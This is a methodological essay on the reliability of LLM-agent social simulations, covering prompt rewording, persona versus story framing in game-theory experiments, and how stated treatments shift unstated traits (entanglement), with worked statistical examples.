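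Across the persona, framing and memory experiments, Ye and colleagues report A for 12 pairs of presentations in each of four models, or 48 combinations. Interaction amplified the difference in 9 combinations, attenuated it in 15, and produced no detectable change in 24. All six comparisons of memory format in Claude Haiku showed attenuation. The intervals behind these counts are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so a few of the classifications may be due to chance, but amplification was not the usual result.

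The comparison also has a confound. Agents facing a program are told that their opponent follows an unknown fixed policy, while agents facing each other are told that the opponent is another model with the same prompt framing. The second description alone might change how an agent plays, since a player who expects its opponent to reason as it does has some reason to expect matching choices. A therefore combines the effect of interaction with the effect of different instructions. The first round offers a way to separate them, because no agent has seen a move yet and a difference between the two settings can't come from interaction.

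Testing wordings only on single agents is therefore not enough, although trying twenty wordings that way takes much less compute than running full simulations. A wording that barely affects a single agent may greatly affect a group, as Gemini's results show: its S_fixed for prose and list was only 0.070, but its S_LLM was 0.357.

### Persona format in a social network

The same researchers also compared bulleted and prose profiles in their simulated social network about AI regulation. An active agent could post, stay silent, or repost or reply to a neighbour's recent post. The researchers paired runs with the same random seed and compared what each agent did in each round under the two formats.

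With GPT-5.2, the two versions of an agent chose the same type of action in 99.7% of cases, but the same author to repost or reply to in only 55.1%. A researcher who compared only action types would have concluded that the format made no difference.

For the 55.1% figure, Ye and colleagues count a pair of decisions as agreeing only if both have the same target. If an agent writes an original post in both runs, neither decision has a target, so the pair counts as a disagreement. The remaining 44.9% therefore isn't the share of cases in which an agent chose a different target.

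Randomness could account for some of the rest. The agents' words vary from run to run, so after a few rounds the paired agents see different posts and may not have the same authors to choose from. Comparing two sets of runs with the bulleted profile, differing only in their sampling, would show how much agreement to expect when the format stays the same. If those runs also agreed on about 55% of targets, the figure for prose would not be evidence that format had an effect.

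Directional measures are more informative here, because random differences in targets should not consistently favour one kind of target. Ye and colleagues measured how often agents responded to someone with a different stance, which they call cross-group targeting. They also computed stance assortativity, which compares the share of interactions within stance groups with the share expected from each group's activity and popularity. If 60% of interactions stayed within groups and 30% were expected to, assortativity would be (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43. A higher value means a stronger echo chamber. The table shows agreement between paired decisions, then the change from the bulleted profile to prose.

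| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of action | 99.7% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 66.3% |
| Same target | 55.1% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 14.4% |
| Cross-group targeting, percentage points | +5.15 | −0.93 | +2.31 | −7.35 |
| Stance assortativity by round 15 | −0.194 | −0.002 (n.s.) | −0.035 | −0.023 (n.s.) |
| Share of interactions within groups | −0.051 | +0.010 | −0.023 | +0.072 |

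Prose profiles weakened the echo chamber in GPT-5.2 and Gemini. In DeepSeek, agents with prose profiles more often chose targets who shared their stance, and the share of interactions within groups rose, but assortativity didn't change significantly. Whether prose strengthened DeepSeek's echo chamber therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures a researcher uses, the within-group share or assortativity. Ye and colleagues note that their results don't establish that choices of target caused the change in the network, because they observed both without manipulating the targets directly.

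The effect of a format change is also a useful baseline for judging other effects. In GPT-5.2, raising the probability that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity by 0.068. Switching from bullets to prose, an arbitrary choice of layout, changed it by 0.194, nearly three times as much. In Claude Haiku, activity had the larger effect, at 0.103 compared with 0.002 for format. To find out whether the effect of activity depends on format, a researcher would have to run both activity levels in both formats.

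### Rewording an epidemic model

Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, found much less sensitivity to the prompt in a different kind of simulation. Their 100 agents live in an invented town, Dewberry Hollow, during an outbreak of a virus called Catasat. Each day the program gives every agent a prompt with its name, age, personality traits, job and state of health, along with the percentage of the town newly infected the day before. The model's response determines whether the agent stays at home. Agents who go out meet five others, and each contact between an infected and a susceptible person can spread the virus. Two agents are infected at the start, and a run lasts up to 50 days.

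The outcome is a mobility curve, which relates the share of agents going out to the previous day's new infections. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each version five times:

- Agents who "knew about" the virus instead were "aware of" it.
- Agents "learned about" it instead of knowing about it.
- A sentence about working to support oneself became one about going to work despite already having enough savings.
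- All 100 agents had female names instead of half male and half female ones.
- Fifty agents were called Jose and fifty Maria.

They fitted a regression to each version together with the baseline. The published coefficients let us calculate the share of agents who would go out on a day after 2% of the town fell ill. The baseline share varies slightly from row to row because each comparison has its own regression.

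| Change to the prompt | Baseline | Changed version | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is aware of" | 50% | 48% | No |
| "Learns about" | 48% | 38% | Yes |
| Enough savings | 52% | 60% | Yes |
| All female names | 51% | 51% | No |
| Jose and Maria | 49% | 47% | No |

Williams and Hosseinichimeh had predicted the result for "learns". Someone who learns about a virus has only just heard of it, and might be more cautious than someone who already knew. On this reading, the word changed a fact about the agent, and the model's response was reasonable. But the wording changed the result by about ten percentage points, and few people would notice the difference when editing a prompt.

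The researchers expected agents who could afford to stay at home to do so more often, but these agents went out more. The new sentence mentions savings, but it also describes someone who goes to work without needing the money. The researchers suggest that the model treated such people as enjoying their jobs, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of savings alone.

The researchers were concerned that names such as Betty and Jamal might bring out sex and racial bias, but neither name experiment compares names like these. With half the town called Jose and half Maria, opposite reactions to the two names could also cancel out in a town-wide average.

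The paper dates from August 2026, but its runs are probably about three years older. It identifies the model only as ChatGPT and estimates that a run cost about $2 as of June 2023. *Crowd* (2024), which describes a framework for simulating social networks and rebuilds the epidemic model, identifies the language model in the original as ChatGPT-3.5. Williams and Hosseinichimeh caution that their results may hold only for the version of ChatGPT they used.

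*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) ran the original prompt on a DeepSeek model and, over 462 decisions, reproduced the general pattern: agents stayed at home more when they had symptoms and when infections rose, and the response to rising infections levelled off. The levelling off was much stronger, with a coefficient of −1.77 against −0.65 in the original. The paper did not test the rewordings. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), compares 21 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same framework. In most of them, personas affected behaviour in the same direction, but the size of the effects differed several-fold.

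The contrast with the cooperation game doesn't necessarily mean that epidemic simulations are more robust. The "aware of" test changed one short phrase in a long prompt and kept the layout, whereas the persona experiment rearranged the entire description of the player. The feedback also differs, since a defection in the cooperation game can provoke more defections. In Dewberry Hollow, agents who go out more cause more infections, which then lead agents to stay at home and partly offset the shift in behaviour. A mobility curve also compares days with equal infections, so it doesn't directly show whether a rewording changes the number of people who fall ill.

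### When a rewording seems to make no difference

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Williams and Hosseinichimeh conclude that synonymous prompts left their model's outcomes unchanged, but they tested one pair of phrases, which they describe as very close, with five runs of each version.

Their regression overstates the amount of evidence. For "is aware of", the 383 data points are days from about ten runs, and days in the same run, like the villagers' withdrawals, are not independent. The uncertainty about "is aware of" is therefore probably wider than the regression implies, and the evidence that "learns" matters is weaker, though a ten-point difference in the expected direction is still worth taking seriously.

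To show that two wordings are equivalent, a researcher has to set a margin beforehand and check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

In the invented village, suppose a researcher rewrites "draw water" as "take water" throughout and sets the margin at 0.05, and that the share of withdrawals within quota varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five runs of each wording, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 either side of the estimate. If the two averages came out identical, the result would be non-significant, but it would not show equivalence, because the interval would still include differences more than twice the margin. Bringing the interval within the margin takes about 23 runs of each wording, and more if the averages differ.

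That would show only that the two wordings produce equal levels of compliance. To compare the effect of the public notice under each wording, the researcher has to run both wordings with and without the notice. The difference between the two effects combines the randomness of four sets of runs instead of two, so with the same margin and the same variation between runs, the researcher needs about 44 runs in each set, or 176 in total, to check one pair of wordings.

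## Separating the effect of the persona from the effect of the story

Many simulation studies go beyond paraphrasing a prompt and change the agent or its situation. The persona describes who the agent is, such as someone cautious or bold. The story describes the situation the agent faces, such as a shared reservoir or a business deal, while the rules and payoffs stay the same. If researchers change both at once, they can't tell which one altered the behaviour.

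### The same payoffs in different company

An early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four one-off two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game appeared in five contexts: a summit between nations, a meeting of two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy, a talk between colleagues who both want promotion, and a chat between friends. Within each game, the payoffs were the same in every context. Each model made 300 choices for each of the 20 combinations of game and context.

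GPT-4 mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cooperated in all four games when the other player was a friend. Lorè and Heydari scored the influence of each game and context by how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices without it. For GPT-4, the games averaged 0.158 and the contexts 0.049. Friendship scored 0.161, while the other four contexts averaged about 0.02. For GPT-3.5, every context scored higher than every game, but no score exceeded 0.016 because the model tended to defect regardless of the game or context.

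These results can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the story because the prompts change the agent's goal along with its role and its relationship to the other player. The chief executive's goal is the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's goal is whatever most benefits the friendship and fits the agent's personal values. Both goals are "measured in points", so the numbers match, but the points stand for different things. When GPT-4 cooperates with a friend, it may be doing what the prompt asked.

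*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports a gap in cooperation of 31 percentage points between the friendly and business contexts. It recalculates that gap from published rates, apparently for the same games, payoffs and contexts, so the figure isn't independent evidence.

Experiments on later models give mixed results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents cooperated less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities. *SODE* (2026) found that stressing the long run shifted a reasoning model's cooperation but had little systematic effect on an instruction-tuned model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a common pot, as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution barely moved, from 93.5% to 94.0% of the maximum, whereas the share of free riders among o1-mini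 agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The paper's conclusion that the framing left the core behaviours unchanged seems too strong, since o1-mini's free riding fell by about a third and Llama had almost no room to contribute more.

Models also differ widely under the same stories. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as high-stakes stories, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action best for both sides together in 98% of cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

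### One persona in three stories

The cleaner approach is to keep the persona text fixed and change the story. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) does this with three text games. In Crystal Island, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a research island. In Sequential Diagnosis, a support engineer traces a fault in a company's computers. In Mansion Mystery, a detective solves a diamond theft.

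All three games have the same structure. The agent classifies the problem, identifies it, traces its source and resolves it, in four separate stages. At each turn it picks from a menu of four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move between six locations. It can use each source only once per stage, and between stages the program clears everything from the agent's context except the previous answer.

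Each of the ten personas describes a way of learning in about 80 words. For example, one prefers conversation, another reads carefully and verifies, a third likes hands-on testing, and a fourth thinks about the big picture. Wang and colleagues ran every persona in every game with LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, using seven scenarios per game and three trials of each, for a total of 1,890 sessions. None of these models is recent. Each agent also plays alone, so the study doesn't show what happens when agents respond to one another.

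The table gives the average share of each kind of action for GPT-4o. The other two models show the same pattern: most reading in the computer story, most talking in the disease story and most testing in the crime story.

| Story | Read | Talk | Test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% | 41% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% | 29% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% | 24% |

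For reading, talking and testing, the story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. Movement in LLaMA was an exception, where the persona explained 25% of the variation and the story 21%. A classifier given 16 measures of an agent's behaviour identified the story almost perfectly, but identified the persona only 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

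Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and attribute them to associations in the training text, such as the one between medicine and consultation. To test the idea, they registered a prediction that agents would talk more in a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, than the average for the other three. The agents did talk more (21.3% versus 17.7%). Replacing the action names with meaningless codes didn't weaken the tendencies. In the disease story, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions, though this test had only seven sessions per story.

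Personas had large effects within a single story, so the claim that the story overrides the persona needs qualifying. In the computer story, personas explained up to 64% of the variation, and with LLaMA in the disease story, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across personas. The headline ratio compares the average effect of a persona across stories with the average effect of a story across personas, so a persona's opposite effects in two stories can cancel out.

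The ratio also depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. Half of the ten personas don't imply a particular action, while the stories come from three very different settings. Personas such as a recluse and a gossip would probably have produced a larger persona effect.

A classifier can fail to recognise personas in a new story even if each persona has the same effect in every story, so its failure doesn't prove that a persona's effect depends on the story. One classifier, trained on one story and tested on another, was right 10.4% of the time, almost exactly chance. After training on the computer story, it labelled 96.7% of sessions in the disease story as the sociable persona, because nearly everyone talks more there than in the computer story.

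Wang and colleagues' consistency index avoids this problem by measuring how a persona differs from the average agent in the same story, then correlating those differences between stories. When persona labels were shuffled, the index exceeded 0.33 only 5% of the time. At least five of LLaMA's ten personas exceeded that value and none of GPT-4o's did, so whether a persona's differences persist across stories depends heavily on the model.

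The stories may also differ in more than their surface. The role changes with the story, so a student who likes conversation becomes an engineer who likes conversation. The computer story has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, although this can't explain a gap as large as the one between 6% and 29%. In the computer story, reading was also associated with success for all three models, which suggests that documents were more useful there. In the other stories, the action that the story encouraged was associated with success for some models and failure for others. Some of a story's apparent influence could therefore be a reasonable response to where the answers were.

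### Instructions that survive a change of story

Wang and colleagues suggest that a persona carries over between stories when its words refer to an action that exists in every story. They rewrote the sociable persona for GPT-4o, replacing "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". Its consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which they report as a 95% drop. But the original value was already below the 0.33 mark, and the new text is much harder to read. A plain sentence about liking to work things out with others would have better tested the effect of removing those words.

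A second rewrite changed a persona that wants to cover every source, and consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The starting value is puzzling because the main experiment found a consistency of about zero for the same persona in GPT-4o. The measure is so unstable that the size of either drop means little.

Direct orders worked better than descriptions. When the prompt required at least 60% of actions to be of one kind, agents took more actions of that kind in eight of nine combinations of order and story. The required kind's share of actions still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. An order to test had no effect in the crime story, where testing made up under a fifth of actions. Wang and colleagues think the story had already raised testing as far as it would go, but the rule that each source could be used only once may also have left agents with too little to test.

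### How the agent learns who it is

There is no neutral way to write a persona. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of introducing the same demographic group. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or presented the details as interview answers. It also identified the group by a plain description, a labelled category, or a surname and title. The researchers tested these prompts for 15 groups on five open models, asking for self-descriptions, social media profiles and, for eight of the groups, answers to survey questions.

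Interviews and surnames produced fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, and mostly produced more varied self-descriptions. When an all-English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person plainly described as Hispanic, 98.8% of the self-descriptions weren't in English. With the interview format and the same description, all were in English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change in format raised the non-English share from 2.8% to 12.6%.

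The survey answers changed less. In the model closest to human opinion, the interview format reduced the distance from real answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group in words. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. The format made no difference when a surname signalled the group. Surnames also led models to add unrequested details, such as making a Mr. Jeanbaptiste a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues therefore recommend using names only with caution. When two simulated groups behave differently, part of the difference may come from how the prompt introduced them.

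Researchers often have a language model write the personas, since writing a hundred by hand is slow, but the resulting characters can behave alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models tend towards an "average persona" and that diverse descriptions don't guarantee diverse behaviour. In one example, GPT-4 and people playing a number-guessing game favoured the same few numbers, but GPT-4 chose the others much less often. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed explicitly checked how much behaviour varied.

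When a model writes the personas, the story can also influence them. If the prompt says that the characters will share a scarce reservoir, the model may give them opinions about water. It is safer to generate the personas before giving the model any story, save them, and use the same text with every story.

### Crossing every persona with every story

A crossed design runs every persona in every story. With persona p and story s, the average outcome of a combination is

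Y(p, s) = μ + α(p) + β(s) + γ(p, s)

where μ is the overall average, α is what the persona adds on average over stories, and β is what the story adds on average over personas. These are the main effects. The interaction, γ, is whatever a particular combination adds beyond the two. If γ is zero throughout, a persona has the same effect in every story.

Suppose the four villagers in the invented village are either all patient or all ambitious. In one story, four neighbours look after the reservoir together. In the other, the reservoir supplies four farm businesses. Everyone is a farmer in both stories, and the quota, the water, the names and the rules for talking are the same. The table shows the share of withdrawals within quota.

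| Persona | Neighbours | Businesses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ambitious | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.675 |

The main effect of being patient is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and the main effect of the neighbourly story is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The 0.15 is the average of a persona effect of 0 among neighbours and 0.30 among businesses, so it does not match the effect in either story. The difference between those two effects, 0.30, measures the interaction.

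A researcher who ran only the neighbourly story would conclude that personas don't matter. One who compared patient neighbours with ambitious businesses would find a gap of 0.40 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the persona and how much from the story. In this table, the story explains 2.8 times as much of the variation between cells as the persona does, but that ratio doesn't show that ambition nearly halves compliance among the businesses.

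The interaction, which is the difference between the two persona effects, is harder to estimate than the main effects. Suppose results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each combination gets 25 runs. The standard error is then 0.02 for a main effect and 0.04 for the interaction, so estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs. A persona effect can disappear because an outcome is already near its maximum, as Llama's contributions were in the public goods game.

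As with wordings, more runs don't make up for having few stories. The main experiment by Wang and colleagues has 1,890 sessions but only three stories. Some combinations of persona and story may make no sense, such as a head of state negotiating a promotion. The researcher should then drop either that story for every persona or that persona from every story, and limit the claim to the personas and stories that remain.

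Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that an average can be badly misleading. They ran 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, covering every combination of five models, five languages, four pairings of personas and ten payoff scales. Each scale multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each persona was a single line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the cooperative persona replaces the selfish one.

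| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With small penalties, every model cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish. Qwen and Grok also did so with larger penalties. Han and colleagues leave the cause open. It may be the story, a criminal interrogation. A "cooperative" suspect is usually one who helps the police, which in the classic version of the game is defection. This wouldn't explain why the size of the penalties matters, but it is easy to test by running the same two personas in a story without police.

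The reservoir study is still about the effect of the public notice, so the researcher has to run each of the four combinations with and without it, for eight conditions in total. The notice might work only on ambitious businesses, since everyone else already keeps closer to the quota.

### When a framing effect is a finding

People respond to stories too. Lorè and Heydari cite a 2004 study by the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people made different choices in the same game depending on whether it was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. A simulation of people that did not reproduce this difference would be wrong, so whether a framing effect is an error depends on the study's claims.

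If the claim is about incentives, such as whether a higher fine reduces overuse, the story is a nuisance variable. The researcher should estimate the fine's effect under several stories and report how much it varies. If the claim is about how a named model behaves when deployed, the framing effect is itself a result, useful to anyone who plans to use the model in both settings. An example is the finding that the same personas raised cooperation at one payoff scale and lowered it at another.

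A claim about people is harder to settle, because the simulated effect should match the human one in direction and approximate size. Wang and colleagues argue that narrative priors aren't sensible adaptations, since they often fail to help the agent succeed. But people also have habits that don't help them, and it is normal for an engineer to go straight to the logs. To find out whether people share the models' habits, researchers would need to have people play the same three games. This is feasible for at least one of them, since Crystal Island began as an educational game.

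It helps if theory predicts an intervention's effect in advance. Han and colleagues chose payoff scaling because, in standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged, so scaling should have no effect. They note that this prediction assumes an agent that cares only about the stated penalties, and that people do respond to the size of the stakes. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, so no single rate describes it. Judging whether Grok can stand in for people would require testing human players at the same stakes.

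Stories rarely come with such a prediction. For a claim about a real irrigation district, the best guide to which story to use is how its farmers describe the reservoir. If some treat it as common property and others as a business input, the study needs both stories, perhaps in the same village.

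## Changing one variable without changing the others

A researcher who simulates a village with and without a public notice needs to change only the notice. This is hard in a text-based simulation because a prompt states only a few facts about a situation, and the model fills in the rest as it writes. Changing a stated fact may also change the facts the model fills in, an effect called entanglement. For example, if the price of a box of cereal goes up, the simulated shopper may become someone who uses a more expensive store.

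### Why the missing facts depend on the treatment

A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, and it learned what fits from text about a world where certain circumstances tend to occur together. For example, villages that post lists of who used how much water are probably short of water more often than other villages, or have had trouble with theft. A model that reads about such a list may well continue with a dry summer or a suspicious neighbour. If an experiment compares a village that posts a list with one that doesn't, the two simulated villages may therefore differ in more than the list.

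Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, trace the problem to the order in which traits and treatment are set. In a trial with people, a person's traits exist before the treatment. In a simulation, the prompt gives the treatment and a few traits, and the model fills in the remaining traits only as it writes the response. The treatment can therefore change traits that should have existed before it. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health-coaching chatbots. The model may start writing him as a serious athlete if the chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, and as someone less active if it keeps to generalities. If the second chatbot gets a higher rating, it may be more helpful, or the man it talked to may be easier to please.

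Let a be the treatment condition, L the traits that the prompt states and u the ones it doesn't. The average simulated response is

E[Y | a, L] = Σᵤ E[Y | a, L, u] × P(u | a, L)

In a randomised trial, the last term is P(u | L), because assigning people to a condition doesn't change who they are. In a simulation, this term can differ between conditions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of having different people.

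Some invented numbers for the reservoir show the size of the problem. Suppose the public notice raises the share of withdrawals within quota by 0.05 whatever the village's past. Suppose also that a history of water theft raises the share by 0.10, because villagers keep an eye on the pump. The prompt doesn't mention theft, but the model writes as if there had been some in 20% of private runs and 60% of public ones. The comparison then gives

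0.05 + (0.60 − 0.20) × 0.10 = 0.09

Nearly half of the apparent effect comes from the difference in history. Comparing the two prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, since neither mentions theft.

Some errors in a simulation don't distort the estimated effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how Perkowski (2025) divides a model's error about a person into a part that is the same in both conditions and a part that depends on the condition. The first part cancels when the researcher subtracts the result in one condition from the result in the other. If the simulated Tomas is a little too generous in both conditions, the estimated effect of the notice can still be right. Errors from entanglement belong to the second part, which doesn't cancel.

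Realistic answers are therefore little reassurance that a simulation estimates treatment effects accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured both realism and the accuracy of treatment effects on the same simulated individuals and found that the two diverged systematically.

### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (last revised November 2025) give the clearest demonstration of entanglement. They chose a popular Walmart product, such as Cinnamon Toast Crunch or Tylenol, from each of the 40 leading categories of packaged goods in American shops. They set eleven prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to simulate the shopper and collected 50 answers for each product at each price.

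They first gave the model a product and its current price and had it fill in a fact that the prompt left out: what the shopper paid last time, what a similar product from another brand costs, or how many days remain before the product expires. All three numbers rose with the price. An experimenter who changes a price tag cannot change these facts, because the shopper's last visit is over and the rival product already has its own price.

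Gui and Toubia recruited 1,000 people to represent the US population, of whom 991 passed the attention checks, and asked each whether they would buy each of the 40 products at a randomly chosen price. These people's purchases fell as prices rose. The simulated shoppers' demand curve was an inverted U, with purchases rising with the price at first and then falling. Removing the price of zero, which was probably rare in the model's training data, didn't change that shape.

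The filled-in facts fit the curve fairly well. A low price is less of a bargain if it comes with an early expiry date and a memory of equally low prices, and there is less reason to switch away from a high price if the rival is expensive too. But the researchers collected these facts and the purchase decisions from separate prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the facts caused the decisions.

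The people may also have been less blind to the design than the model, because each person saw 40 prices in a row, some absurd, and could have worked out that the prices were random. The model received one price at a time. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference in procedure, and it could account for part of the gap between the curves.

### Setting a price and observing one

A stated price can be read as one that merely occurred or as one that somebody set. The notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes these readings. P(Y | D) is the probability of outcome Y among cases where D happens to have some value, while P(Y | do(D)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets D to that value. For a cola at $12, P(Y | D) describes shoppers who come across such a price, many of them perhaps at airports and stadiums. P(Y | do(D)) describes shoppers in an ordinary supermarket after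 the manager changes the price to $12.

Gui and Toubia prove that no model, however capable, can answer two questions correctly from the same prompt if their correct answers differ. Let q₁ be the question about a set price, with correct answer a₁, and q₂ the question about an observed price, with a different correct answer a₂. If the researcher uses the same prompt p for both, the model f gives the same response f(p) to both. If f(p) = a₁, then f(p) ≠ a₂.

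They also show what goes wrong when a model answers the second question and the researcher wanted the first. Suppose that demand follows Y = βD + U, where U is everything unstated that affects the purchase. The slope in observational data is

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

Suppose raising the price by a dollar lowers a shopper's chance of buying by 6 percentage points. If the higher price also makes the model simulate a richer shopper, whose wealth raises that chance by 4 points, the simulated chance of buying falls by only 2 points.

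The impossibility theorem rules out a model that answers both observational and interventional questions correctly, but not one that answers only the interventional questions correctly, which are the ones experimenters care about. A model that always treated a stated price as an intervention would simulate experiments correctly and fail only when a user wanted an observational forecast. Whether any model behaves this way is an empirical question. Gui and Toubia think it unlikely because training text is mostly observational, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

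Ambiguous wording can't be the whole explanation either. When the researchers asked people much the same question, they got an ordinary demand curve. A person who reads a price already has an income and a memory of the last shopping trip, and the price can't change them. Ambiguity causes errors when the respondent's circumstances aren't already fixed. It is also harmless when the two correct answers are the same, which happens if nothing else that affects the outcome usually accompanies the treatment.

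Extra detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia describe a prompt in which a customer has read an article about sugar and health, then sees a cola with its sugar content, its price and a soda tax. The researcher might have been varying the article, the sugar label or the price, and each possibility is a different experiment. The prompt would have to state what was varied to make clear which experiment the model should simulate. A clear prompt makes a correct answer possible but doesn't guarantee that the model will give it.

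### Drift in other models

Lin and colleagues tested six models newer than GPT-4o-mini, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on surveys and conversations instead of shopping. In the survey, a simulated respondent with a stated age and sex read a statement that favoured one answer to a question that reveals political leanings. In the conversations, a chatbot praised or disparaged a book or film. The researchers asked about traits that neither treatment could change in a real person, such as race, citizenship and whether the person had heard of the book before.

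The answers differed between conditions in most combinations of model and setting. In the film conversations, the two models that the researchers considered weakest drifted very little, which the researchers attribute to a weaker ability to infer context. If they are right, better models will tend to drift more. But one of the two, the small Gemma-3-4B, drifted more than any other model in the survey, so the trend is far from established.

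Some of the survey evidence is also weaker than the rest, because the traits that were supposed to stay fixed included answers to five other political questions. A leading statement could well change those answers in real people.

### The cost of stating more facts

The obvious remedy is to state the missing facts so that the model can't infer them from the treatment. Gui and Toubia gave their simulated shoppers an age, income, occupation and other demographic details, which improved the demand curve but didn't fix it. For Coca-Cola, they also stated the price of a rival product, which they fixed at Coca-Cola's regular price of $8.26. The demand curve then became a step, with the 500 simulated customers buying at any price up to $8.26 and at none above it.

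Real shoppers often don't notice what the next brand costs. By stating the rival's price in the prompt, the researchers held it fixed but also made it the deciding factor. Psychologists call this focalism, which means giving too much weight to whatever a description mentions. Economists who analyse human data avoid this trade-off because they add variables to the analysis after people have made their choices, so adding them can't affect those choices.

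In another test, Gui and Toubia added facts in twelve stages and compared the simulated purchases with those of a panel of people whose traits they knew. They measured error as the average gap between simulated and real purchase probabilities.

| Facts in the prompt | Latest addition | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics | 0.225 |
| 15 | How readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Impatience | 0.099 |
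| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Loss aversion, financial literacy and numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Four attitudes and decision styles | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

The error fell by more than half when the researchers added one relevant fact, then doubled as they added more. They suggest focalism as the reason, but they added the facts in only one order, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of which facts they chose. Risk aversion might have raised the error even if they had added it second. The error with all 30 facts was still smaller than with the demographics alone.

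Lin and colleagues also found that the choice of facts matters. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. Religion reduced it, and so did answers to questions written specifically for the treatment and outcome. Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Run both conditions and ask the simulated person for a missing fact in each.
2. Pick one of the answers at random, from either condition, and write it into the persona for both.
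3. Start again from the beginning with the longer persona, and stop once the drift is small.

Taking answers from both conditions avoids giving every simulated person the traits associated with one condition. Stopping early matters because each new fact lengthens the prompt and narrows the range of people it describes. The procedure often worked, though it helped little with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the drift had been distorting them. Facts that nobody asked about can still bias a settled estimate.

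In the invented village, a researcher could state that nobody has ever stolen water, but every villager would then have theft in mind before drawing any. Storing the fact in the agents' memories makes it less prominent, since it reaches a prompt only when the program retrieves it. On every other turn, the prompt again leaves open whether anyone has stolen water.

### Telling the model about the experiment

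Researchers normally keep human participants blind to the design, so that people don't act out what they think the experimenter wants. Gui and Toubia argue that simulations need to reveal the design to the model, because a price described as random is not evidence of anything else. In their unblinded prompt, they state that a survey draws the price at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw.

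For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the error from 0.532 to 0.397. Across the OpenAI models tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, the improvement ranged from 1% to more than 60%. Answering "50%" to every question would be off by at most 0.5, so the blind GPT-4o-mini did worse than that rule, and the informed one was still off by about 40 percentage points on average.

Training helped far more. After fine-tuning on human answers about other kinds of product, GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.134 with blind prompts throughout and 0.113 with informed ones. Describing the design helped most when the training data were mixed. Adding 10,000 observations from Amazon, which recorded only purchases and not decisions against buying, raised the blind version's error to 0.233 but the informed version's only to 0.120. Most of this increase could be avoided without informed training, since a model trained on the mixed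 data with blind prompts had an error of 0.126 when the final question described the design.

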